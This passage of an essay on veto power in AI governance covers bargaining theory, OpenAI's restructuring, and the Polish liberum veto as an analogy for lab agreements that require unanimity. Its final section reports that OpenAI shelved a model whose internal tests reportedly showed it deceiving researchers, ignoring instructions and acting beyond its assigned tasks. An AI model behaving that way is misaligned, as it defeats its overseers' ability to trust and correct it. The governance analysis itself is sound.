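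In Salvatore Nunnari's (2021) model of bargaining, each agreement stays in force until the group reaches another. The veto holder eventually gets almost everything, whatever the starting division and however patient the members are. It may accept a smaller share for a while to win support for later changes. Nunnari's laboratory experiments supported the main predictions. So a department that can veto releases may gain a great deal over several years even if it asks for little on any one of them.

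OpenAI's 2025 restructuring showed that the power to withhold consent can be valuable. The company needed Microsoft's agreement, and negotiations lasted for months. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. These terms also reflected Microsoft's earlier investment of more than $13 billion and its agreement to give up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

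The attorneys general of California and Delaware also bargained over the restructuring, but they asked for public protections. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would give up control of the business, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with both states. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement offered stronger protections than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants.

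Bargaining over consent can improve a decision if the veto holder asks for something that serves the veto's purpose. A safety committee is doing its job when it approves a model in return for better safeguards. If it asks for a larger budget instead, it is selling its approval, even if it spends the money on safety research, because the model is no safer when it is released.

Such bargains may also not last. One critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement should the structure make a stock market listing difficult. OpenAI would already have completed its restructuring, so their refusal would hurt it less than it would have in 2025.

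### The liberum veto

Under the *liberum veto*, any member of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end the session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had already agreed. Władysław Siciński is usually credited with first breaking up a Sejm this way in 1652, when he opposed extending its session. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any legislation.

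Foreign governments and rich Polish nobles paid deputies to object. Unanimity made this cheap because a buyer needed only one willing deputy to stop a law. For a release board that needs all nine votes, the danger is therefore mostly that a competitor will pay a member to delay a release. Buying approval for a dangerous release would be much harder, since the buyer would have to win over every member who objected.

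Noble deputies could get round the veto by declaring the Sejm a *confederation*, an association for an emergency or a particular purpose, which decided by majority. A confederated Sejm passed the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the veto. Władysław Konopczyński, who wrote the classic early twentieth-century study of the veto, considered it a major cause of the state's paralysis. Others see it more as a symptom. The Sejm had sought near-unanimous agreement for generations before 1652 without collapsing, and powerful nobles and foreign armies could probably have obstructed reform under any voting rule. The economist Dalibor Roháč argued in 2008 that unanimity had suited a nobility divided by religion, because a minority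 that feared persecution had good reason to want a veto.

This disagreement matters for any agreement among AI labs that requires unanimity. If the unanimity rule itself ruined the Sejm, the labs should avoid it. If outside pressure ruined the Sejm, the rule might work while the labs trust one another but fail once some of them have more to gain from obstruction. The confederations suggest that members who badly need a decision will eventually find another procedure, although the Commonwealth found a lasting one too late.

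### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report on the internal tests, cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

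Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The press reports attribute the decision to the company and do not identify who made it. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate. There is no public sign that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee ordered a halt, so management probably declined to propose a release.

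The committee may still have mattered. Executives who expect a veto have good reason to withdraw a model before anyone uses it, and the committee had already asked for two delays. But the executives would also have withdrawn the model if they had agreed with their safety staff, or had decided that customers would not want an agent that ignored instructions, so the reason can't be determined from the outcome alone.

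Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it had other new products to sell. By Gangwar's account, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models only the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is evidence that a safety test can stop a flagship model at a leading lab, but it is much weaker evidence that the committee's veto would hold if management wanted to release a model and had nothing else to offer.
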